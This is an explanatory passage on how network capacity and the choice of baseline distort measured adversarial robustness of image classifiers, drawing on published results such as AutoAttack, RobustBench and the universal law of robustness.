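# How the Capacity of the Base Classifier Affects Adversarial Robustness Results

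## What a robustness experiment measures and what capacity means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known cases are images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, and GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, mislabelled it. Researchers have since proposed many defences. They test a defence by applying it to a neural network, attacking that network and counting the test images it still labels correctly.

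The count depends on both the defence and the network it is applied to. Published experiments use networks with about ten thousand to a few hundred million adjustable weights, and the same defence can look weak on one network and strong on another.

### The parts of the experiment

The experimenter starts with a dataset of labelled images, split into a training set and a test set, and picks a network, the base classifier. The experimenter then adds a defence, which either changes how the network is trained or adds a component around it, such as a filter that cleans each image before classification. The next choices are the attack, a procedure that searches near each test image for a version the network misclassifies, and the perturbation budget ε, which limits how far the search may go. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε is the most that any single pixel value may change. Under the ℓ2 norm, it limits the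 Euclidean length of the whole change. The ℓ∞ norm is far more common. Croce and Hein (2020) collected 49 defended models from recent papers in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and 43 of them aimed at ℓ∞ robustness.

A robustness experiment measures clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

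An early result on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shows how people use the second number. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments at ε = 0.25, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, and a network trained on perturbed digits misclassified 17.9%. Robust accuracy therefore rose from 10.6% to 82.1%, a defence gain of 71.5 points over the undefended baseline. Some of that gain may come from extra width, because the defended network had 1,600 units per layer, while the standard network of that type for the task had 240.

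### Adversarial training and the attacks inside it

Training on perturbed inputs is called adversarial training, and most later work builds on the version by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

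Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image with correct label y, drawn from the data distribution D, and δ for the perturbation. L is the loss, which grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, attacks the current network to get perturbed copies, updates the weights on those copies, and repeats with the next batch.

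Mądry and colleagues note that, for a fixed set of allowed perturbations, the lowest value this objective can reach depends entirely on the architecture. A network with too little capacity cannot reduce it much, and the smallest ones they tried predicted a single class for every image.

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so attacks approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

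$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign of the gradient at each pixel indicates whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss. Using only the sign, the attacker moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then clips the result to the valid range of pixel values, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

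The reason for using the sign comes from linear models. If a model computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$, the most damaging change under an ℓ∞ cap is ε·sign(w), which shifts the sum by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 784 small changes add up in the same direction. FGSM is exact for a linear classifier but only a rough approximation for a deep network, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible perturbation.

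Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project back (the Π in the formula): any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value returns to the edge of the allowed range.
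5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on pixel values from 0 to 255. An attacker with more time can also restart PGD from several random points and keep any result that fools the network.

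### Why the number is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defences, that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. An attack can only estimate it. Each success proves that the network is vulnerable at that image, but a failure may only mean that the attacker searched badly. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true value but never lower. The following figures for Mądry and colleagues' networks show how much the measured value can change while the defence and architecture stay the same.

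| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as used in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Stronger PGD (MNIST: 100 steps, 20 restarts; CIFAR-10: 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| AutoAttack | 88.5% | 44.0% |

The last row comes from Croce and Hein, who attacked versions of the two networks with slightly lower clean accuracy (98.53% and 87.14%). They had built AutoAttack because ordinary PGD requires the user to choose its settings, and a poor choice can make a defence look more robust than it is. PGD's fixed step size is one weakness, and the usual cross-entropy loss is another. When a network gives its predicted class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a gradient-based attack fails although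 adversarial examples exist. An improved PGD with cross-entropy loss left one CIFAR-10 defence with 79.67% accuracy, while the full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are PGD variants that adjust their step size automatically, starting at 2ε and halving it when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network gains no protection from being overconfident. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the output scores, not gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four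 attacks fail.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of the 49 models. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. Figures from before 2020 should therefore be treated with some suspicion, whatever the network. AutoAttack's own figures are only tighter upper bounds on robust accuracy. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) lowered its figure for one CIFAR-10 defence by another 0.33 points. RobustBench excludes classifiers that are random, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop at test time from its ranking, because standard attacks are unreliable on them.

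A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein cite a verified accuracy of 93.32% for one MNIST network, close to the upper bound of 93.96% from AutoAttack. Such a small gap is unusual. Certificates often understate robustness by a wide margin, especially for networks that were not trained to be certified.

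### Capacity and its stand-ins

Capacity is the range of functions a network can represent and learn. A network may not learn every function it can represent. A classical theorem shows that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any reasonable function, including one that resists perturbation, but as Goodfellow and colleagues remark, the theorem does not address whether training will find that function. No one measures capacity directly, so papers report parameter count (the number of adjustable weights), depth (the number of layers) or width (the number of units or channels per layer).

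*Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) shows how depth, width and parameter count are related. A residual network is built from blocks that each add a correction to their input, which makes deep networks easier to train. WRN-28-10 is a residual network with 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the standard thin version. The number of parameters grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width, because widening the layers multiplies both the inputs and the outputs of each one. Doubling the width from WRN-40-4 to WRN-40-8 raises the count from 8.9 million to 35.7 million.

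Networks with similar parameter counts can differ in accuracy. WRN-40-8 and WRN-28-10 are within a million parameters of each other, yet Zagoruyko and Komodakis measured errors of 4.66% and 4.17% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The smaller WRN-22-8, with 17.2 million parameters, also beat WRN-40-8, with an error of 4.38%. Depth can also mislead, because a deeper network may have fewer parameters. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) lists 11.17 million parameters for a ResNet-18 (a residual network with 18 layers) and 9.13 million for the 28-layer WRN-28-5. Making several layers share weights, as in *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025), reduces the parameter count without changing depth or width.

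Parameter count is also only loosely related to accuracy under attack. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports 61.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a redesigned network with 39.4 million parameters, and 60.07% for an earlier method on a network with 267 million.

Effective dimensionality is an attempt at something better than counting. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived it for modern networks. Take the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the k weights, with eigenvalues λ₁ to λₖ, and choose a constant z > 0:

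$$N_{\text{eff}}(H,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

A large eigenvalue adds nearly 1 to the sum and corresponds to a direction in weight space that the data determines well. If the weights can change along a direction with almost no effect on the predictions, its eigenvalue is near zero and adds almost nothing. With z = 1 and eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.01, the sum is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.01, so three weights count as about 1.9.

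Effective dimensionality can fall as parameter count rises. When Maddox and colleagues widened a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), effective dimensionality fell once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data, and test performance improved. *Complexity Matters* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2024) compared effective dimensionality with robustness across several families of image networks. Networks with lower effective dimensionality mostly lost a smaller proportion of their accuracy under attack. Parameter count tended to correlate with robustness within a family of architectures, but hardly at all between families. Some families were exceptions, and Khachaturov and Mullins claim no causal link.

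Effective dimensionality is an awkward measure of capacity for comparing defences because adversarial training lowers it. An experimenter can hold the architecture fixed while switching a defence on and off, but cannot do the same with effective dimensionality, which describes what a trained network uses rather than what the architecture could do. The name is also ambiguous. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) defines a similar-sounding quantity from a different matrix, the Fisher information, and under certain conditions that quantity grows in line with the parameter count. Parameter count, stated together with the architecture, remains the practical choice.

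### The networks and datasets in use

| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Smallest MNIST network in Mądry and colleagues: two convolutional layers (2 and 4 filters), 64 hidden units | about 13,500 |
| Their main MNIST network: two convolutional layers (32 and 64 filters), 1,024 hidden units | about 3.3 million |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million |

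The two MNIST counts are calculated from the layer sizes, assuming padding that preserves the image size and 5×5 filters, which *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used in a network of the same layout. About 98% of the 3.3 million weights are in one fully connected layer, so that network is much further from a ResNet-18 than the totals suggest. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) gives the counts for the largest networks and for WRN-34-20, a common intermediate choice with 186 million parameters.

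Four datasets recur, all with ten classes.

| Dataset | Images | Training / test | Usual ℓ∞ budget (pixels from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28×28, greyscale | 60,000 / 10,000 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothing, 28×28, greyscale | 60,000 / 10,000 | no settled value |
| SVHN | house-number digits, 32×32, colour | 73,257 / 26,032 | varies; 0.02 is one choice |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, 32×32, colour | 50,000 / 10,000 | 8/255 (about 0.031) |

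*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, 2017) introduced that dataset as a direct replacement for MNIST, with the same image format and split. The SVHN counts come from Hugging Face's *Street View House Numbers* data card and the image format from TensorFlow's catalogue; the budget of 0.02 comes from *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021). Papers write the CIFAR-10 budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on how they scale pixels. The MNIST budget can be nearly ten times larger because almost all MNIST pixels are either black or white. It still has a ceiling, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey.

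Researchers often change the network along with the dataset. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019), for instance, applies one defence to a small convolutional network on MNIST and to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The difference between two such results combines the effects of the images and the network.

### One defence, two networks

Suppose a laboratory tests one defence on CIFAR-10 twice, with different base classifiers. The first has four layers, laid out like the MNIST network in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018): two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, then fully connected layers of 100 and 10 units. With 4×4 filters that halve the image's height and width at each convolutional layer, it has about 215,000 parameters. The second is a WRN-28-10, which has about 170 times as many. The defended WRN-28-10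 scores higher under attack. How much of that score is due to the defence rather than the size of the classifier?

Such differences are large enough to matter even between networks much closer in size. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with an established form of adversarial training and measured robust accuracies of 50.64% for a ResNet-18, 54.44% for a WRN-28-10 and 57.14% for a WRN-70-16. Robust accuracy varied by only ±0.39 points across ten trainings of the WRN-28-10, so chance does not explain the differences between the networks. For comparison, in 2020 Gowal and colleagues used a WRN-70-16 to improve the best result without extra training data by 3.46 points. The larger network in the laboratory's test may have fitted the defended task better, or the attack may have worked less well on it. The laboratory cannot tell from two robust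 accuracies alone whether the gain came from one of these effects or from the defence. It also needs a baseline on each network and evidence that the attack is equally effective on both.

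## How a weak baseline changes the measured gain of a defence

Suppose the laboratory also trains each of its two networks with ordinary adversarial training as a baseline. The defence under test modifies that training in some way. The robust accuracies below are made up and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Constructed example | Small network | Large network | Change from small to large |
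|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38% | 53% | +15 points |
| With the defence | 43% | 54% | +11 points |
| Defence gain | 5 points | 1 point | −4 points |

The defence adds 5 points on the small network and 1 point on the large one. If the laboratory had trained the defence on the large network and the baseline on the small one, it would have reported a gain of 54 − 38 = 16 points. This can happen without any intent to mislead, when authors copy the baseline's score from an older paper, written when networks were smaller, and run their own method on a current network.

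### Splitting a mixed comparison

Let $R_D$ be robust accuracy with the defence and $R_B$ the robust accuracy of the baseline, each on a small network S or a large network L. Adding and subtracting $R_B(L)$ splits the mixed comparison into two terms:

$$R_D(L) - R_B(S) = \underbrace{[R_D(L) - R_B(L)]}_{\text{defence gain on L}} + \underbrace{[R_B(L) - R_B(S)]}_{\text{effect of capacity}}$$

In the example, 16 = 1 + 15, so capacity accounts for 15 of the 16 points. A second split goes through the defended small network and gives 16 = 5 + 11. Both sums are correct, and they disagree because the defence does not have the same effect on the two networks. The interaction measures that disagreement:

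$$I = [R_D(L) - R_B(L)] - [R_D(S) - R_B(S)]$$

The interaction is the change in defence gain between the two sizes, here 1 − 5 = −4. If it is zero, the gain is the same on both networks. If it is negative, the defence helps less as the network grows. Someone who plans to use the defence on a large network needs the gain on L, so the first split is usually the one to report.

A mixed comparison can also understate a defence's gain. If a researcher tests the new defence on the small network and the baseline on the large one, the measured gain is 43 − 53 = −10 points. A researcher who saw only that number would probably drop the defence, even though it helps on both networks.

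The capacity term covers everything that differs between the two baseline models, including how well the attack works on each. In one test, *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found a gap of 10.14 points between networks of width 1 and width 16 with a standard PGD attack, but a gap of 0.41 points with a repaired attack.

### Two published cases

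In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) report enough results to separate the effects mixed together in their comparison with earlier work. They added four blocks that smooth the internal feature maps of a ResNet-152 and trained the whole network adversarially on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network kept 55.7% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. The previous best under the same attack was 27.9%, from adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its perturbed copy. The abstract compares these two figures, which differ by 27.8 points.

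The older figure came from a different network, Inception-v3, and a different training system. Xie and colleagues trained a plain ResNet-152 on their own system, and it reached 52.5%, so the blocks added 3.2 points and the other 24.6 came from the network and the rest of the set-up. Depth probably explains only a small part of those 24.6 points, because a plain ResNet-101 reached 49.7%. In the body of the paper, they describe the comparison with the older method as one between whole systems.

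*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) comes closer to filling in all four cells. Its method trains on images from a newer image generator. The older method, by Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), also used generated images. With one million of them each, the two methods had these robust accuracies on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255:

| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
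|---|---|---|
| Older method (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 32.06% | 34.64% |
| Newer method | 35.65% | 38.69% |
| Gain over the older method | 3.59 points | 4.05 points |

Comparing the newer method on the larger network with the older method on the smaller one would give a gain of 38.69 − 32.06 = 6.63 points, of which 4.05 come from the method and 2.58 from the larger network. The newer method on the smaller network still scores 1.01 points higher than the older method on the larger one. The interaction is +0.46 points, which is too small to interpret because repeated training of one network can shift its score by a few tenths of a point. The methods also differ in batch size and training length (400 passes through the data for the newer one, 800 for the older), so the 4.05 points are not due only to better images.

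### A baseline that fails to train

A defence's measured gain is most inflated when the baseline has not learned its task. The smallest networks of Mądry and colleagues, for example, predicted one class for every image. Such a network scores 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes, and no attack can lower that score because its prediction never changes.

Suppose a new defence starts with weak perturbations and strengthens them gradually, and the same small network now reaches 30%. The 20-point gain is real for that network, but it comes from preventing a training failure. The gain may be close to zero for a larger network that already trains without trouble.

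A baseline can also be weak when it is the same size as the defended model. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods on the same ResNet-18. Most were fast forms of adversarial training, which replace the many PGD steps with one or a few. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD training scored 44.33% under AutoAttack. It scored 50.49% when Pan and Yao tested a running average of the weights kept during training. NU-AT, one of the best fast methods, scored 50.10%, which is 5.77 points above the first baseline and 0.39 points below the second.

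More than a dozen fast methods beat the plain baseline, but none beat the baseline with weight averaging. The averaged baseline is the fair comparison, because Pan and Yao gave the fast methods weight averaging too. The fast methods can still be useful, since NU-AT trained in less than half the time, but that is a gain in speed rather than robustness.

Smaller training choices affect the measured gain too. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compares the settings that different papers used on the same architecture and finds them so inconsistent that the differences could outweigh the gains from the methods. It also cites benchmarks in which PGD training with early stopping matched almost all the improvements that later methods had claimed. Conversely, poor settings can make a method that works look useless.

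### Floors and ceilings

A weak network can also hide a gain. If both the baseline and the new defence leave a small network predicting a single class, both score 10% and the measured gain is zero. This result doesn't show whether the defence would help a network large enough to learn the task. A perturbation budget that is too large has the same effect on a large network, because it pushes both scores to the bottom of the scale.

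The most common baseline with about zero robust accuracy is an undefended network. RobustBench lists an undefended WRN-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Undefended networks of other sizes will usually score about zero at that budget too. The "gain over an undefended network" is therefore just the defended network's robust accuracy, including whatever the extra capacity contributed. This means that an undefended baseline does little to control for capacity, even if it has the same architecture as the defended network. A baseline trained with an established defence controls for capacity much better, because its score can change with the size of the network.

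An attacker may leave an image unchanged, so any image that the network already misclassifies counts as a failure under attack. Robust accuracy therefore can never exceed clean accuracy. This limits small networks more, because adversarial training often lowers their clean accuracy as well.

A five-layer convolutional network on RobustBench, trained for provable robustness, is an extreme case of a weak baseline. It classifies only 44.73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when they are clean and 32.64% under AutoAttack. A new defence could therefore add at most 12 points of robust accuracy to this network unless it also raised clean accuracy. The same limit is 20 points for the WRN-94-16 at the top of the leaderboard, which has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

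### Differences and ratios

Some researchers try to remove the effect of the ceiling by dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy. The ratio is the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack. It can reverse a ranking. Take two invented models:

| Constructed example | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 35% | 35 | 0.50 |
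| Model B | 90% | 42% | 48 | 0.47 |

Model B classifies more images correctly than Model A, with or without an attack. Model A still looks better on both the points lost and the ratio, because its accuracy was lower before the attack.

The same reversal occurs on RobustBench. The five-layer network has a ratio of robust to clean accuracy of 0.73. The WRN-34-10 from Mądry and colleagues has a ratio of 0.51, with 44.04% robust accuracy and 87.14% clean accuracy, though it is 11.4 points more accurate than the five-layer network under attack. A network that always predicts the same class has a perfect ratio of 1.0.

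Robust accuracy is the better measure for ranking defences because it measures how many images the model classifies correctly under attack. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy helps explain why robust accuracy changed. If a larger network raises robust accuracy but leaves the ratio the same, clean accuracy has risen in proportion, and the share of correct predictions that survive the attack has not changed.

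Whether a defence appears to help large networks more than small ones also depends on how the gain is measured. Suppose a defence raises robust accuracy from 20% to 30% on a small network and from 50% to 62% on a large one. The large network gains more in percentage points (12 against 10) and in the share of remaining errors removed (24% against 12.5%), but less relative to its baseline (24% against 50%). A paper that claims a defence "works better on large networks" therefore needs to state which measure it uses. Percentage points are the usual choice and the easiest to check.

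### Parameters that come with the defence

Some defences, such as the denoising blocks of Xie and colleagues, make the network larger. One version of the smoothing operation has no parameters, but each block also contains a convolution with trained weights. The gain of 3.2 points over a plain ResNet-152 therefore combines the effects of smoothing and of four additional blocks. A cleaner baseline would have four ordinary blocks of similar size in the same places. Size is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the much larger increase from 101 to 152 layers added only 2.8 points.

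A defence can add a complete second network. Two of the top ten CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench combine a robust WRN-70-16 with a ResNet-152. One of them, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. A single WRN-70-16, trained with the same number of synthetic images as the robust half of MixedNUTS, has 93.25% and 70.69%. MixedNUTS is thus about 2 points higher in clean accuracy and 1 point lower in robust accuracy. Measuring how much of the clean gain comes from the mixing rule would require a baseline with the same total number of parameters, such as a single larger network.

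### What RobustBench holds constant

RobustBench fixes the dataset, the perturbation budget and the standard attack, but entrants choose their own architecture and training data. Croce and colleagues warn that such factors strongly influence the final performance and that readers must account for them when comparing techniques. They mark entries trained on extra data, which they say gives a clear advantage, and they make the table searchable by architecture. The ranking still puts all the entries in one list.

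On the CIFAR-10 list, a ResNet-18 variant trained with 100 million synthetic images ranks above a WRN-70-16 trained without any, with 58.50% robust accuracy against 57.61%. The WRN-70-16 has more than twenty times as many parameters. Filtering by architecture helps only partly, because entries with a plain WRN-70-16 still range from 57.14% without extra data to 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images.

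Some methods appear on the list at several sizes, so a reader can compare methods at the same size. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* and *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, both from 2021, share three architectures. The first used 100 million synthetic images, and the second used 1 million.

| CIFAR-10, best known robust accuracy | ResNet-18 variant | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
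|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| Difference | 1.84 points | 2.65 points | 1.90 points |

The methods differ by about 2 points at every network size. Comparing the best score in the table with the worst would give a difference of 9.44 points, of which 7.54 come from the larger network.

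The order of another pair of methods also depends on the network. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* scores 52.48% on a ResNet-18 and 57.81% on a WRN-34-10, while *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* scores 51.06% and 58.04%. The first method leads by 1.42 points on the smaller network and trails by 0.23 points on the larger one, which is close enough to call a tie. Comparing the methods on different networks would produce much larger gaps. The first would lead by 6.75 points if it alone used the WRN-34-10, and the second would lead by 5.56 points if it alone did.

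A weak attack can inflate the measured gain of a defence even when the defence and its baseline have the same architecture. MeanSparse adds an operator to an already trained network, so its natural baseline is the same network without it. On the WRN-94-16, MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and the baseline scores 73.71%, a gain of 1.57 points. An attack adapted to the operator lowers the MeanSparse score to 73.10%, and the gain disappears. On the CIFAR-100 list of RobustBench, the score of MeanSparse on a WRN-70-16 falls from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below its baseline at 42.66%. The two versions did not face identical attacks, so these small deficits do not prove that the operator reduces robustness.

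Because leaderboard entries differ in architecture, training settings and use of extra data, Pan and Yao fix the first two and ban extra data. This isolates the effect of the training method at one model size, but detecting an interaction between method and size would require testing at least two sizes.

### Clean accuracy and VanillaBench

The choice of baseline matters for the cost of a defence as well as for its gain. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took 186 defended models from RobustBench and subtracted the clean accuracy of an undefended model from that of each one. He did this with several undefended baselines, including the most accurate model on record for the dataset and a model matched to the architecture of the defended one. The mean differences, in percentage points, were:

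| Dataset and budget | Defended models | Against the best undefended model | Against an architecture-matched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The best undefended CIFAR-10 model classifies 99.50% of images correctly, and few defended models use an architecture that could reach that accuracy. In the first row, using an undefended baseline with the same architecture as the defended model removes 4.4 of the 12.0 points of apparent accuracy loss. The unmatched baseline makes the defences look worse than they are because here it is too strong rather than too weak.

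Some of the 4.4 points come from leaving out unmatched models rather than from better matching. Bunzel found matches for only 96 of the 98 models. The five-layer network, 54.77 points below the best undefended model, is evidently one of the two left out, since the largest gap among matched models is 15.76 points. Without that network, the mean of 12.0 would fall to about 11.6.

Bunzel did the matching by hand. For each defended model, he identified the underlying architecture and looked up its undefended accuracy in a public code repository or in the paper that introduced it. If the defended model used a modified design, he matched it to the nearest standard one. When he found no published accuracy, he used a related architecture as a proxy. Of the 184 matches across the four rows, 94 are proxies.

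A proxy can be a weak baseline. Bunzel matched the WRN-70-16 to an undefended WRN-40-8, a much smaller network with 95.34% accuracy. He lists the WRN-28-10 at 96.0%, so the WRN-70-16 has a lower baseline than a network about a seventh of its size. If an undefended WRN-70-16 would be at least as accurate as a WRN-28-10, this understates the accuracy lost by defending it by at least 0.66 points. In the ℓ2 comparison, a defended WRN-70-16 has 95.51% clean accuracy, which is 0.17 points above its baseline, but the proxy could easily account for that difference.

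Restricting the comparison to exact matches changes the average for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ only slightly, from −7.59 to −7.92 points, with 41 models left. On CIFAR-100 the average changes from −17.47 to −13.96, with only 10 left. These shifts do not directly measure the error from proxies, because removing the proxies also removes the models matched to them. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, so the fall from 17.88 to 8.52 points on that row is the strongest evidence that architecture accounts for much of the apparent loss. These numbers are best taken from Bunzel's tables, because some of his figure captions contradict them. According to one caption, no defended CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%.

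Networks with the same architecture can still be trained differently. Bunzel uses 96.0% as the reference accuracy for an undefended WRN-28-10, while the undefended WRN-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.78%. That 1.2-point difference is about a sixth of the mean accuracy loss he reports for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. He proposes evaluating defended and undefended models under one protocol, and training undefended versions of the large networks for which he now has to use proxies.

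## Why resisting perturbations takes more capacity, and what happens to networks that lack it

Some baselines are weak because the network never learned the defended task. There may be no setting of its weights that gives a robust classifier, or training may fail to find one that exists.

### Points and boxes

A network classifies its training images correctly if its decision boundary puts each image on the right side. To classify them robustly, it must also keep every point within ε of an image on the same side as that image. These points form a box around the image under the ℓ∞ norm and a ball under the ℓ2 norm. Mądry and colleagues draw a set of points that a straight line separates, then add a box around each point, and the line cuts through some of the boxes. A boundary that avoids every box has to bend, and a network needs more capacity to represent a boundary with more bends.

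Kim and Wang (2022) give a numerical example in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*. The left class is a tight cluster of points centred on (−1, 0). The right class has two clusters, centred on (1, 7) and (1, −7). An attacker may move any point by up to 1.6 units. The vertical line midway between the classes separates the points almost perfectly, but it is only 1 unit from each centre, so the attacker can push nearly every point across it.

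No other straight line solves the problem. A line that stays 1.6 units clear of both right-hand centres also stays 1.6 units clear of the point halfway between them, (1, 0). That point is only 2 units from the left-hand centre, and a line would need a gap of at least 3.2 units to pass between them and stay 1.6 units clear of each. A curved boundary can stay 1.6 units clear of all three centres, because each right-hand centre is 7.3 units from the left-hand one.

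| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical line | almost 100% | about 0.2% |
| Slanted line that gives up the lower cluster | about 77.5% | about 77.5% |
| Curved boundary | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Same class for every point | 50% | 50% |

The figures for the slanted line assume that 45% of the right-hand class lies in the lower cluster, the split Kim and Wang used when they trained classifiers on this example. The classifier in the last row is useless because it ignores its input, yet under attack it does far better than the accurate vertical line.

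Capacity cannot help if the classes lie too close together. In another of Kim and Wang's examples, two classes fill the left and right halves of a square with sides of length 1, so they touch along the middle. With a budget of 0.1 and 60% of the points on the right, no classifier, whatever its capacity, can err on fewer than 16% of points under attack.

### What the theory proves

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity*, constructed tasks with the same structure as the three clusters. In each task, a simple classifier is accurate even when random noise disturbs the input, but every simple classifier fails under an ℓ∞ attack. More complex classifiers resist the attack, and for some of the tasks they must be exponentially more complex. Nakkiran proves that robustness can require more capacity, but whether it does for handwritten digits or photographs has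 to be tested by experiment.

Fitting the training set robustly is also easier than being robust on new images. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult*, Li and colleagues (2022) study ReLU networks. When two classes are well separated, a moderately oversized network can be robust on every training point, but to be robust on new points it may need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the input dimension, even if a linear classifier gets the clean points right. If the data vary in only a few ways, the network needs fewer parameters, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of those ways. These are worst-case results, so real images may require fewer parameters.

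The best-known result is the universal law of robustness, from Bubeck and Sellke (2021) in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of a network, which is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. A small constant guarantees some robustness. If a network outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and its Lipschitz constant is L, no perturbation shorter than 1/L can bring the output to zero. For n training examples of dimension d and a network with p parameters, the law states that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

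$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

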